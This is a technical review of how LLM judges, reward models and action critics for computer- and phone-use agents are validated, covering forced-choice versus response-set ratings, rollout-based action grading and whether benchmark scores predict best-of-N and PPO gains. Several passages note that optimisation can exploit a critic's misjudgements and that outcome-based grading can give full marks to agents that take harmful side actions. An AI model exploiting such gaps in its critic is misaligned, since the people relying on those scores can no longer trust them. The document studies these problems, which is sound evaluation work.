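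Unlike a majority vote, KL divergence compares whole distributions, so it can account for a 32% to 68% split among people. For each option, it multiplies the human share by the logarithm of the ratio of the human share to the judge's share, then adds the results. But it still ranks judge K first because it uses only forced choices.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend squared error as the measure for response sets. Judge K differs from people by 48 percentage points on Yes (32% against 80%) and 12 on No (68% against 80%), so its error is 0.48² + 0.12², or about 0.24. The judge's score is the average of this error over all items.

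A second proof in the study shows that if a better result on one agreement measure doesn't always mean a better result on another, the two measures will give opposite rankings for some pair of judges and some set of human ratings. Judges J and K are one such case. The experiment matters because the proof doesn't show how often this happens with real judges.

### How the experiment worked

The conference version of the study tests nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. An August 2025 preprint, which describes the method in detail, also has 11 tasks but only eight models. The tasks include rating texts for relevance, fluency, coherence, factual consistency and toxicity. The preprint's models include GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Small and Llama 3.3 70B, all of them now several generations old.

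Guerdan and colleagues sampled each model's ratings ten times per item and collected both forced choices and response sets. They then used each agreement measure to pick the best judge. For each of two uses, they checked how much worse that judge performed than the one they would have picked by testing for that use directly.

- In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to suppress. Decision consistency is the share of items on which the judge and the human ratings lead to the same decision.
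- In prevalence estimation, the judge estimates what share of outputs have some property, such as toxicity. The error is the difference between the judge's share and the human one.

A judge can be good at estimating prevalence but poor at matching people's decisions on individual comments. Suppose people would flag 20 of 100 comments, and a judge also flags 20, but only ten are the same. Its prevalence estimate is right, but its decision consistency is 80% because it wrongly flags ten comments and misses ten.

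### The human response sets were simulated

The existing datasets contained at least three human ratings per item, but every rating was a forced choice. Guerdan and colleagues therefore had real response sets only from the models, and they simulated the human ones.

The simulation uses a number called β, the chance that someone who chose the negative option also found the positive one reasonable. For a toxicity question:

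Share finding Yes reasonable = share choosing Yes + share choosing No × β

If 32% of raters choose Yes and β is 0.3, the share who find Yes reasonable is 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.3, or about 52%. If β is zero, that share is 32%, the same as in the forced choices. For it to reach 80%, as in the earlier example, β would have to be about 0.71.

Nobody knew the true β for people, so the researchers tried a range of values based on those they had measured for the models. The models' values varied widely, from 0.1 to 0.53 on one fluency task, so some models were much more likely than others to reject a text they also considered acceptable. This is the study's direct evidence that judges resolve doubtful cases differently. People's values may lie outside the models' range.

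The simulation also unrealistically uses the same β for every item in a task. With a β of 0.3, 30% of simulated raters would find Yes reasonable even for a plainly harmless comment that no rater called toxic. Any two comments with the same forced-choice split also get the same simulated response sets, even if raters were sure of their answers on one and torn on the other. The simulation therefore leaves out the same difference between items that forced-choice ratings don't record.

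Using one β per task amounts to moving the threshold. With a β of 0.3, requiring that at least 50% of people find Yes reasonable is the same as requiring that at least 29% choose it. One Yes vote from three raters would then be enough to suppress a comment, whereas a majority vote would need two. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people are more open to Yes than their forced choices suggest, by the same amount on every item.

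### What the 31% measures

The study's main result is that standard validation can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets, though the average loss is smaller.

The August preprint gives the figure as 30%, from the toxicity task. Forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight models on that task. But Mistral Small was best when judged against the simulated response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's. The 31% in the conference version appears to measure the same kind of loss with one more model in the comparison.

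The preprint doesn't make clear whether the 30% loss is relative or in percentage points. If Mistral Small had agreed with people on 90% of comments, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have agreed with them on 63% if the loss is relative, or 60% if it is in percentage points. Either loss would be serious for a content filter.

The best judge also depends on which models are compared. In an example from the study's code repository, the best judge is OpenAI's o3-mini, which wasn't among the preprint's eight models. Forced choice ranks o3-mini fourth.

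### When forced choice does little harm

Forced-choice ratings can still lead to the right judge. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, selecting by Cohen's kappa gave the same judge as selecting by the prevalence test.

On a fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one version of KL divergence, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent texts most accurately. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Both this result and the SNLI one assume a β of zero for people, so the mistake came entirely from how the judges handled doubtful cases.

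Averaged over tasks, models and thresholds, measures based on a single forced choice led to worse choices of judge even when β was small. KL divergence did almost as well as the response-set measure until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, then the gap widened. So the case for collecting response sets depends on β, how often people who choose No would also accept Yes, which the study did not measure. If β is usually 0.1, keeping the full distribution of forced choices may be enough.

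The comparison also favours response sets by design. Guerdan and colleagues define good filtering and good prevalence estimates in terms of the shares of raters who find each option reasonable, and their recommended measure compares those same shares, so we would expect it to do well. The useful results are how much is lost by forced choice and when that loss is small.

### Recommendations and costs

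Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the rating task wherever possible. For pairwise comparisons, that means offering a Tie option and telling raters when to use it. If this isn't practical, they recommend collecting response sets and using a measure such as squared error to compare the judge with human raters.

Teams that already have forced-choice ratings can reuse them by collecting both kinds of rating for a small sample, estimating how people pick when several options fit, and applying that estimate to the rest. In the experiment, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing exactly how people pick. But that result also relied on simulated human ratings, and estimating one β per task is much easier than estimating a different one for each kind of item.

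A team that can't collect response sets can still check whether the same judge ranks first at several values of β. If it does, the missing data probably don't affect the choice of judge. The code repository suggests this kind of sensitivity check.

The study gives inconsistent advice to teams that have only forced-choice ratings. The preprint recommends KL divergence from the human shares to the judge's, while the repository recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that treats the two distributions symmetrically. The preprint's version of KL divergence heavily penalises a judge that almost never picks an option people often choose. The reverse version, which performed worse, penalises a judge for picking options people almost never choose.

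Response sets needn't take more computing, but they may take more of the raters' time. According to the repository, marking both Yes and No could be quicker than struggling to choose one, while a question with many options could take longer. The overall effect on raters' time is still an open question. Raters might also mark everything to avoid thinking, which would make the ratings useless.

The repository also reports that quick, noisy response sets are still good enough for choosing between judges, because the errors are in the human ratings and affect every judge. This makes sense for random errors, which on average add the same amount to every judge's squared error. It is less convincing for systematic errors, because if hurried raters mark both options too often, the comparison will favour judges that do the same. In either case, measuring a judge's absolute quality requires more careful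 ratings.

The model assumes that raters with the same response set have the same chance of picking each option. But a strict rater may always choose Yes in doubtful cases, and a lenient one may always choose No. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Applying response sets to actions

All 11 tasks rate properties of a text, so no one in the study used response sets to grade how much an action helps an agent. The 31% therefore can't be used to estimate how often forced grades lead developers to pick the wrong action critic.

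The same problem could still arise, for example on BBBench's YouTube screen, where the channel menu could be suboptimal or a distractor depending on what counts as progress. An annotator who finds both grades reasonable still has to pick one. If annotators usually pick suboptimal and a critic usually picks distractor, the critic loses marks even if both would accept either grade. MobiBench doesn't address this, because it allows several valid actions on a screen but gives each action only one label.

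Full specification is harder with more grades. Four grades have 15 possible response sets, so covering every combination would take 11 options beyond the four single grades. Most combinations are unlikely, since few actions could reasonably be either optimal or an unrelated error. Three extra options, one for each pair of neighbouring grades, would probably cover most doubtful cases.

Annotators would also need a separate way to say that they don't know. Otherwise, someone who has never opened the channel menu might mark both suboptimal and distractor, giving the same response set as an annotator who knows the menu and finds both grades reasonable.

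Researchers could use the response sets to decide which comparisons are fair. If annotators mark the channel menu as either suboptimal or a distractor, and the search bar as a distractor, the two sets overlap and a test could leave that pair out. The critic should order the remaining pairs correctly under any reasonable grading. BBBench has few suboptimal actions, so there might not be many pairs of a suboptimal action and a distractor left. Counting them would at least show how much of the critics' poor performance on such pairs could come from doubtful grades.

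The study's framework covers only ratings with a fixed set of options. Many action critics, including BBCritic, produce continuous scores, which researchers would first have to convert into grades. Content filtering, one of the study's two uses, is close to a veto, but neither use is like best-of-N selection. A judge could match people closely over thousands of separate comments and still have trouble telling Add to Cart from the cart icon on one screen.

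## Grading actions by carrying them out

Researchers can grade an action by carrying it out and measuring how the agent fares afterwards. This avoids having to decide whether the action counts as progress, which annotators can reasonably disagree about, as with opening the channel menu on BBBench's YouTube screen. Researchers save the state of the phone, computer or game, carry out one candidate action, and let the policy continue. They restore the saved state and repeat this several times for each candidate. A candidate's grade is its average outcome, such as the share of continuations that completed the task. BBBench's emulator checks did not continue past the next screen.

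In *What Makes a Good Move?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) grade moves by playing them out in 2048, a puzzle game in which the player slides numbered tiles and scores points when equal tiles merge. From each saved board they try all four moves, following each with four continuations of up to ten moves. On one board, sliding left and sliding right both score 24 points immediately. By the end of the continuations, sliding right has gained an average of 144 points and sliding left 67.

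Yang and colleagues then rescale the grades on each board so that the best move gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so sliding left gets 0.33. Rescaling keeps the order of the moves but hides how much the choice matters. If every move on a board gained either 100 or 101 points, the 100-point moves would still get 0 and the 101-point moves would get 1.

### Testing a critic against real outcomes

In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a critic on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. The agent succeeds if it finishes the task within 40 steps. The critic learns from the policy's own games to estimate that policy's chance of success from a given state. To score an action, the researchers carry it out for one step in a copy of the game and give the critic the resulting state.

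They picked random states from the policy's runs on 274 test games, sampled four actions at each, and ran three continuations of every distinct action. The critic correctly ordered 57% of the 195 pairs of actions that had different success rates. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Yet the same critic was very useful for selecting actions.

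| How the agent chooses at each step | Games completed |
|---|---|
| Takes a single sample | 54.4% |
| Takes the most common of four samples | 56.9% |
| Takes a sample that finishes the task at once, if there is one, and otherwise the most common | 59.5% |
| Takes the sample with the highest critic score | 70.4% |

The third row shows that recognising a finishing move adds less than three points to majority voting. Most of the critic's benefit comes from better choices earlier in the task.

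### How weak ordering can go with useful selection

Pairwise accuracy counts every pair equally, but most wrong choices make little difference to whether the agent succeeds. In 12 of the 195 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none. The critic ordered 11 of these 12 correctly. Guessing would do at least as well only about 0.3% of the time. On the other 183 pairs, the critic was right about 55% of the time.

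Suppose a critic faces 100 choices between two actions. In 95 of them, the actions' success rates differ by 2 percentage points, and the critic guesses. In the other five, they differ by 80 points, and the critic is right 90% of the time. Its pairwise accuracy is only 52%, but its choices raise the average success rate above guessing by 54% as much as a perfect critic's would.

A modest improvement on the most important choices can also add up over a game. If each game had three choices that could ruin it, and the agent got each right 82% of the time, it would complete about 55% of games. Getting each right 89% of the time would raise that to 70%, an increase close to the one in the experiment.

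The gap between the critic's scores gives some indication of which comparisons to trust. On ALFWorld, accuracy was 53% in the half of pairs with the smallest gaps and 71% in the quarter with the largest. The median gap was 0.008, so the critic's scores were almost equal in a typical pair.

Gao and colleagues use this pattern in training. They replay each game up to a random step, try a different action, and compare the two final outcomes. They then weight each training comparison by how well recent comparisons with a similar score gap predicted real outcomes. On ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, one run with this weighting reached 54.9% success. A copy that gave every comparison full weight reached 44.0%, so near-random preferences can substantially lower a policy's success when it learns from all of them.

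Selection also helps less as the policy improves. For another policy trained on ALFWorld, selection raised the success rate from 64.0% to 79.0% partway through training, but only from 89.2% to 94.2% later.

### Three continuations, four possible grades

With three continuations, the measured success rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If an action's true success rate is p, the standard error of the measured rate over n continuations is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 0.5.

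| Continuations per action | Possible grades | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.05 |

This noise makes a good critic look worse than it is. Suppose two actions have true success rates of 55% and 50%, and each is measured with three continuations. When the measured rates differ, the better action has the higher one only 57% of the time. A perfect critic would therefore score 57% on such pairs, which is the overall score of Gao and colleagues' critic. With true rates of 90% and 10%, a perfect critic would score over 99%.

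Noise can also make two equally good actions look completely different. If every action in the 195 pairs had a 50% chance of success, about nine pairs would still have shown three successes against none. No critic could predict differences caused by chance, so getting 11 out of 12 right suggests that most of the 12 differences were real.

Small differences between actions take far more continuations to detect. Applying *CUARewardBench*'s definition of a correct step this way could require distinguishing a 91% chance of success from a 90% one, which would take roughly 7,000 continuations of each action.

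On harder tasks, many grades carry no information. Gao and colleagues repeated the test on 60 ScienceWorld games with five continuations per action. They found that no candidate ever succeeded, and so all got a zero, at 56% of the decision points for their own policy and 74% for a policy trained by a standard method. Where the grades did differ, three critics ordered 47% to 54% of the pairs correctly. The critics did no better on the pairs with the largest score gaps, so the score gap doesn't work as a warning on every task.

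Large gaps were more reliable during ScienceWorld training, mainly because some actions end the task immediately. Late in training, among pairs whose outcomes differed, the preferred action had the better outcome 95% of the time when a world model predicted that one of the two actions would end the task, and 62% of the time when it predicted that neither would.

More continuations can settle a clear case. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent has to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. None of 24 continuations succeeded after the agent focused on air, which it can't put in a box, compared with 19 of 24 after it went to the hallway. An annotator who saw only the instruction and the next observation might have marked focusing on air as progress, because it seems to fit the instruction and the game carries on.

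### Ranking a pool and choosing from it

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how well a critic ranks options from how good its chosen action is. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze, and a world model acts as the critic by predicting how close each short plan will bring the robot to its current target.

At each of 300 saved states, they tested eight plans from each of three sources. For each plan, they restored the full physics state, ran the plan for up to ten steps, and measured how far the robot ended up from the target. No policy took over after the plan ended, so the grades measure short-term progress rather than eventual success.

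| Source of the plans | Rank correlation | Best plan chosen | Error of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search for plans with good predictions | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Proposals generated for the current target | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

Rank correlation is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random orders. Choosing at random would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time. The error measures distance from the target, so lower is better.

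The critic's rankings were most accurate for the recorded movements, but its choices from that pool left the robot farthest from the target. Those movements came from similar starting positions without regard to the robot's current target, so even the best of them may have been poor. The critic chose a better plan from the search pool, even though its rankings there were no better than chance.

The error of the chosen plan is the error of the best plan available plus the extra error from failing to choose it. In an invented example, a critic correctly ranks three plans with errors of 28, 34 and 40, and picks the plan with an error of 28. It ranks a second pool, with errors of 22, 23 and 24, in reverse order and picks the plan with an error of 24, so the robot does better with the second pool even though the critic ranked those plans worse.

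Search can lead an agent to choose plans because the critic misjudges them. As the search continued, the predicted error kept falling, but the real error stopped falling after about 30 rounds because the search was increasingly finding plans whose error the model underestimated. A critic may therefore rank ordinary candidates well but fail on candidates that an optimiser has chosen for their high scores.

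*MA-WAM* (2026), which plans for several simulated agents at once, directly measures how much worse the outcome is when the wrong candidate is chosen. Its selection regret is the best real outcome in the pool minus the outcome of the chosen candidate. If three actions have success rates of 90%, 88% and 10%, the regret is 2 percentage points for choosing the second and 80 for choosing the third, while top-choice accuracy counts both as equally wrong. But regret can be zero when every candidate is bad, so developers also need to check the outcome itself.

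### The grade depends on the policy that continues

An outcome grade measures how well a particular policy does after an action. Suppose a weak shopping agent often has trouble navigating the cart page. It might complete the purchase 20% of the time after Add to Cart and 90% of the time after Buy Now. A stronger agent might complete it 98% of the time after either action.

This is useful to a developer choosing among that agent's own samples, because a route the agent can't finish is a bad route for it. It is a drawback in a fixed test that compares critics over several years, because the grades would need updating as policies improved. The human label "suboptimal" would still apply to the same detour.

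Success rates can also miss differences that human grades record. A capable agent might still buy the sweater after opening the empty cart by mistake, so Buy Now, Add to Cart and the cart icon could all get full marks. Counting steps as well as successes would distinguish between them.

This kind of grading can miss harmful actions in the same way. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) graded each action of a network-repair agent by how much it changed the agent's chance of success. All 19 harmful actions got a grade of zero because the agent's success or failure was already nearly settled when it took them. Grading every action in 30 runs would also have taken 114,520 continuations and an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours.

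### When researchers can't restore the state

Gao and colleagues could return to an earlier state by replaying the actions that led to it, because their text games always respond to the same actions in the same way. Yang and colleagues had to add a save-and-restore function to their games. Both groups also had an automatic measure of the outcome, which many everyday tasks lack.

Desktop software can also be restored, though it is harder. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and reset it before trying each candidate action. Fewer than 1% of the states in completed tasks differed from the live run, mostly because of changes such as adverts on web pages. The researchers left out nine tasks that needed Google Drive credentials or involved websites that block bots.

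Trying an action is of limited use if a model still has to judge the result. With a tutorial for each task, one agent completed 57.4% of tasks when a judge chose among its proposed actions. Showing the judge real screenshots from up to three steps ahead raised this only to 58.0%. Even with these screenshots, the judge often failed to recognise progress or a finished task.

For live websites, *PRO-CUA* (2026) avoids carrying out candidate actions during training because repeated browser interactions require too many resources. Instead, a reward model grades each action from the current screen, without access to its result. Another substitute is a world model, which predicts the next state. On ALFWorld, selecting actions using predicted states reached 66.4%, compared with 70.4% using real ones. But when an action revealed objects the agent hadn't seen, the predictions were exactly right only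 26% of the time.

Restoring a phone doesn't undo what has happened outside it. Running three continuations from each of four buttons on a real shop's sweater page could place 12 orders, and restoring a snapshot can't take back a message that someone has read. Researchers can try such actions safely in a simulated shop with invented customers, but the grade will reflect only the harm that the simulation includes and the success check measures. For example, if the check only confirms the order, an agent that deleted an unrelated recording while buying the sweater would still get full marks.

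## Whether a better test score means a better critic in use

On ALFWorld, a critic that ordered only 57% of action pairs correctly still raised an agent's success rate from 54% to 70%. But developers use tests to choose between critics, so results from one critic can't show whether a test is useful. A test is useful if the critics that score higher on it also give better results when an agent selects actions with them or trains on their scores.

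### How to validate a test

Researchers can check whether a better test score means a better critic in use by scoring many critics on the test, then using each one with the same policy on the same tasks. The policy has to stay the same because selection may help less as the policy improves, as it did on ALFWorld.

They can then calculate how closely the two sets of results agree. Spearman's correlation compares the two rankings, while Pearson's measures how close the scores themselves come to a straight line. Both run from −1 to 1, but they can have very different values, as in this invented example.

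| Critic | Test score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 10% |
| Q | 60% | 33% |
| R | 61% | 32% |
| S | 62% | 31% |
| T | 63% | 30% |

Pearson's correlation is 0.98 and Spearman's is 0. The test scores separate the one very weak critic from the four good ones, but they rank those four in the reverse of their correct order. A developer choosing among the four would do better to ignore the test.

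The uncertainty in the correlation depends mainly on the number of critics. With ten critics, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the test could be useless or very good. With 100 critics, the interval is 0.46 to 0.71. Extra test cases make each critic's score more precise, but they can't make up for having few critics.

### Selection compared with training

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 in this way with 113 reward models. A small chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. The Pearson correlation between the quality of a model's picks and its RewardBench 2 score was 0.87. The 95% interval is about 0.82 to 0.91 if the models are treated as independent, but this is probably too narrow because many share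 a base model or training data.

The Factuality domain predicted the results best. Focus and Ties predicted them less well, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the tasks not requiring those skills. The way Ties is scored may also weaken its predictions, since part of the score depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, which doesn't affect best-of-N selection.

RewardBench 2 was much worse at predicting the results of training. The team used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to a similar level, close to the 60.3 achieved by a version trained directly on the preference data without a reward model.

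Some reward models with top scores on the test did much worse in PPO training. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the chatbot came from different starting models, or when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

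The reward models may differ more than these similar results show, because the team reported the best checkpoint for each one across several training settings. This favours a flawed reward model whose policy improves at first and then gets worse, because the later decline doesn't count.

Best-of-N selection is easier to predict because it closely resembles the test. In both, the reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set, so only the order of the scores matters. Selection also keeps the output close to what the policy already produces. With 16 samples, no answer can become more than 16 times as likely as before, because it still has to appear among the samples.

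Training has no such fixed limit, although developers often penalise the policy for moving too far from its starting point. Over many updates, the policy can move towards answers it rarely gave at first. The reward model may misjudge these answers if neither its training data nor the test contained anything similar. The gaps between scores also affect how fast the policy learns, as Razin and colleagues showed, and a test that checks only the order of answers doesn't measure those gaps.

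### Similar accuracy, different results

An earlier experiment also found that test scores were more closely linked to results when reward models selected answers than when they were used to train a policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each of the ten in turn as the true standard, in place of human judgement, and used the other nine to select answers or train a policy.

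For each reward model, they measured how much of the possible gain it delivered. Suppose a policy starts with 2 points on the true standard. It reaches 6 by optimising that standard directly and 5 by optimising the reward model instead. The reward model has delivered 3 of the 4 possible points, or 75% of the gain.

The Spearman correlation between accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems to understate a correlation of 0.75, but they also found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The link may be even weaker in practice, where reward models differ in more than the amount of noise in their labels.

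They also calculated what the link should look like if a reward model's score were the true score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. In that case, if a reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, the noise in its scores varies as much as the true score, so on average only half of the selected answer's apparent advantage is real. The real share is about 10% at 60% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

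The results didn't always fit this prediction. With one reward model as the standard, true scores hardly fell as selection became more intense. With another, they fell for nearly all the reward models, even though the accuracies were similar. This suggests that some reward models consistently overrated certain kinds of answer, an error that an accuracy figure doesn't distinguish from random noise.

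The link between test accuracy and results in use also depended on which answers were paired in the test. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the pairs compared middling answers with poor ones, and PPO results when they compared top answers with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO pushes the policy further towards top answers. This gives some support to graded tests, which can include both kinds of comparison, with separate results for each.

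The type of prompt also mattered. Accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with the results of best-of-N selection on maths questions, while accuracy on other types of prompt correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. A critic's score on shopping screens may therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles phone settings.

### Comparisons of five or six critics

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher correlation for agents. Its test has 1,136 pairs of responses, each with one right and one wrong, covering perception, planning and safety. Five models served as critics to guide GPT-4o through 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. The agent kept a list of the states it had reached and continued from the one the critic scored highest, going back to an earlier state when the scores dropped.

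The Pearson correlation between the test scores and the results was 0.981. With five critics, the 95% interval runs from about 0.73 to nearly 1, so even the low end would be a strong correlation.

But the five critics ranged from small open models, such as Phi-3.5-vision, to GPT-4o. Many tests of general ability would rank them in a similar order, so the correlation doesn't show that this test specifically measures skill at judging actions. GPT-4o also scores six points above the next model, while the other four are within six points of one another. As in the invented example, a single outlier can produce much of a Pearson correlation.

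*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker link between test scores and performance in use. It tests whether reward models recognise what a particular user wants. Each pair has two good answers, but only one covers the points that matter to the user. The study used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for PPO training, with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model judged the policy's answers against each user's criteria.

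| Measure of agreement | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| NDCG | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Chance that a random order has at least this Spearman correlation | 33% | 25% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that their test faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. They rely partly on NDCG, which here scores the ranking of reward models and gives most weight to the best ones. The test's high NDCG scores, including 0.92, suggest that it ranks the most useful reward models near the top. But two older tests in the same comparison have NDCG scores of 0.66 to 0.70 even though their Spearman correlations are only 0.03 to 0.14, so an NDCG of 0.92 is less impressive than a correlation of 0.92 would be.

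They also argue that the rankings are reliable because each reward model's accuracy has a margin of error of only about three points. The margin is that small because each subject area has 767 to 1,074 test pairs, but having many pairs doesn't reduce the uncertainty from testing only six reward models. Even with that many pairs, some models score too close together to rank, such as the two that score 66.7% and 66.1% on arts questions.

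### BBBench scores and live phone tasks

Sun and colleagues scored critics on BBBench, then tested three of them, and a smaller version of one, on live phone tasks in AndroidWorld. The policy, Qwen2.5-VL, completed 25.5% of tasks without a critic.

| Critic | Whole-list NDCG on BBBench | How the agent used it | Tasks completed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 38.5% | One action at a time | 29.4% | 3.9 |
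| GAIA | 63.5% | One action at a time | 27.2% | 1.7 |
| GAIA | 63.5% | Ranking | 26.8% | 1.3 |
| BBCritic-3B | 80.6% | Ranking | 29.8% | 4.3 |
| BBCritic-7B | 83.2% | Ranking | 30.2% | 4.7 |

BBCritic scored highest on both the test and the live tasks. But GUI-Critic-R1, which had by far the lowest NDCG, still beat GAIA on the live tasks and finished less than a point behind BBCritic-7B.

The way the agent used GUI-Critic-R1 may explain this. The critic judged one proposed action at a time, and the agent tried again after each rejection. The agent therefore relied on the critic's verdicts, whereas the 38.5% comes from the critic's raw logits.

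The procedure itself seems to have made little difference, since GAIA's two results are only 0.4 points apart. But Sun and colleagues didn't run GUI-Critic-R1 with ranking or BBCritic with one action at a time. Running each critic both ways would separate the critic's quality from the procedure's effect.

The differences are also small. With 116 tasks, each task accounts for about 0.9 percentage points, so BBCritic-7B's lead over GUI-Critic-R1 is less than one task and its lead over GAIA with ranking is about four tasks. Several of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of tasks, so they may be averages over repeated runs.

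Even BBCritic-7B's gain over the policy alone is only five or six tasks. Suppose an agent with a critic completed ten tasks that it had failed without one, and failed five that it had completed without one. If the critic had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. BBCritic could well be useful, but AndroidWorld is too small to show that convincingly without many repeated runs.

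The experiment is a limited check on BBBench because it covers only four critics, two of which are versions of BBCritic. Spearman's correlation between NDCG and tasks completed is 0.8, but a random ordering of four critics would do at least that well one time in six. Accuracy at ranking suboptimal actions above distractors puts the critics in the same order as the live results, but this means little because the four accuracies run only from 45.7% to 52.7%, all close to chance.

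A stronger check would include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which beat BBCritic at ranking suboptimal actions above distractors. If the same policy also completed more live tasks with each of them as its critic than with BBCritic, BBBench would look much more useful.

### Larger gains on recorded tasks

BBCritic's gains look much larger on AndroidControl and GUI Odyssey, two sets of recorded phone tasks. The table compares BBCritic-7B with GAIA, using eight samples per step. It shows the percentage of steps on which the chosen action matched the recording. The AndroidControl figures are for high-level instructions.

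| Policy and dataset | Critic | Without critic | With critic | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidControl | GAIA | 60.6% | 63.8% | 3.2 |
| | BBCritic-7B | 57.9% | 67.7% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GUI Odyssey | GAIA | 40.2% | 44.8% | 4.6 |
| | BBCritic-7B | 47.2% | 62.5% | 15.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, AndroidControl | GAIA | 58.2% | 65.6% | 7.4 |
| | BBCritic-7B | 56.6% | 70.6% | 14.0 |
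| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, GUI Odyssey | GAIA | 32.9% | 50.2% | 17.3 |
| | BBCritic-7B | 50.5% | 66.4% | 15.9 |

Sun and colleagues ran BBCritic themselves but took GAIA's figures from the original paper. They compare gains instead of final scores to allow for differences between runs of the policy. This doesn't solve the problem, because the same policy can have very different starting scores on the same dataset. On GUI Odyssey, UI-TARS starts at 32.9% in the GAIA paper and 50.5% in the BBCritic paper. GAIA has the larger gain there, but its final score is slightly below BBCritic's starting score.

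A low starting score leaves more room for improvement. In that comparison, GAIA removed 26% of the errors and BBCritic removed 32%, although GAIA raised the score by more points. The papers may also differ in how they prompted the policy or decided whether an action matched the recording. Results for other critics are even harder to compare, because UI-Genie chose among ten samples and GUI-Shepherd among three.

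BBCritic also had an advantage because it trained on other recordings from both datasets. It learned to pick the recorded action, which is what the results measure, even when another action would also work.

A critic's gain in live use is hard to predict from its gain on recorded steps. On AndroidControl's recorded steps, BBCritic-7B raised the share of correct steps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 57.9% to 67.7%. If steps were independent, this would more than double the share of faultless five-step tasks, from 6.5% to 14%. On AndroidWorld, which is a live test, the share of completed tasks rose by less than a fifth. Although the tasks differ and a live agent can recover from some mistakes, the comparison shows why a gain on recorded steps can't replace a live test.

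BBCritic also helped on tasks unlike its training data. On ScreenSpot-V2, which asks a model to locate a described button or piece of text, BBCritic-7B raised the average from 66.8% to 81.0%. On Mind2Web's web tasks, it raised the score from 57.5% to 61.9% without web training data and to 64.8% with that data.

These gains don't show that agents benefit from a critic that ranks suboptimal actions above distractors, because BBCritic does little better than chance at that. Its benefit probably comes from putting the right action first more often. ScreenSpot-V2 doesn't involve slow routes, since the model only has to find one element. The results also cover only selection. The order of the lower grades would matter more if BBCritic were used as a training reward, but Sun and colleagues leave that to future work.

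### Two answers per prompt or five

A test with more candidates or finer labels could predict a critic's results in use better than a simple one, but checking this requires scoring the same critics with both. Wen and colleagues did this for text, comparing tests that had two answers per prompt with tests that had five. They used another reward model as the true standard, which gave them a complete ranking of every set of answers without asking people to rank them.

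The table shows Spearman's correlation between each test measure and the results. Chatterjee's correlation is a newer measure of how closely one ranking determines another.

| Test | Best-of-N selection | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, accuracy | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Five answers, accuracy | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Five answers, NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| Five answers, Chatterjee's correlation | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |

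The five-answer test predicted the results slightly better than the two-answer test, but in most cases the improvement was smaller than the two-answer test's published margin. The clearer benefit is consistency, since the margin for accuracy fell by more than half. Five answers form ten pairs instead of one, so a single unusual pair has less effect. NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the list, did no better than plain accuracy.

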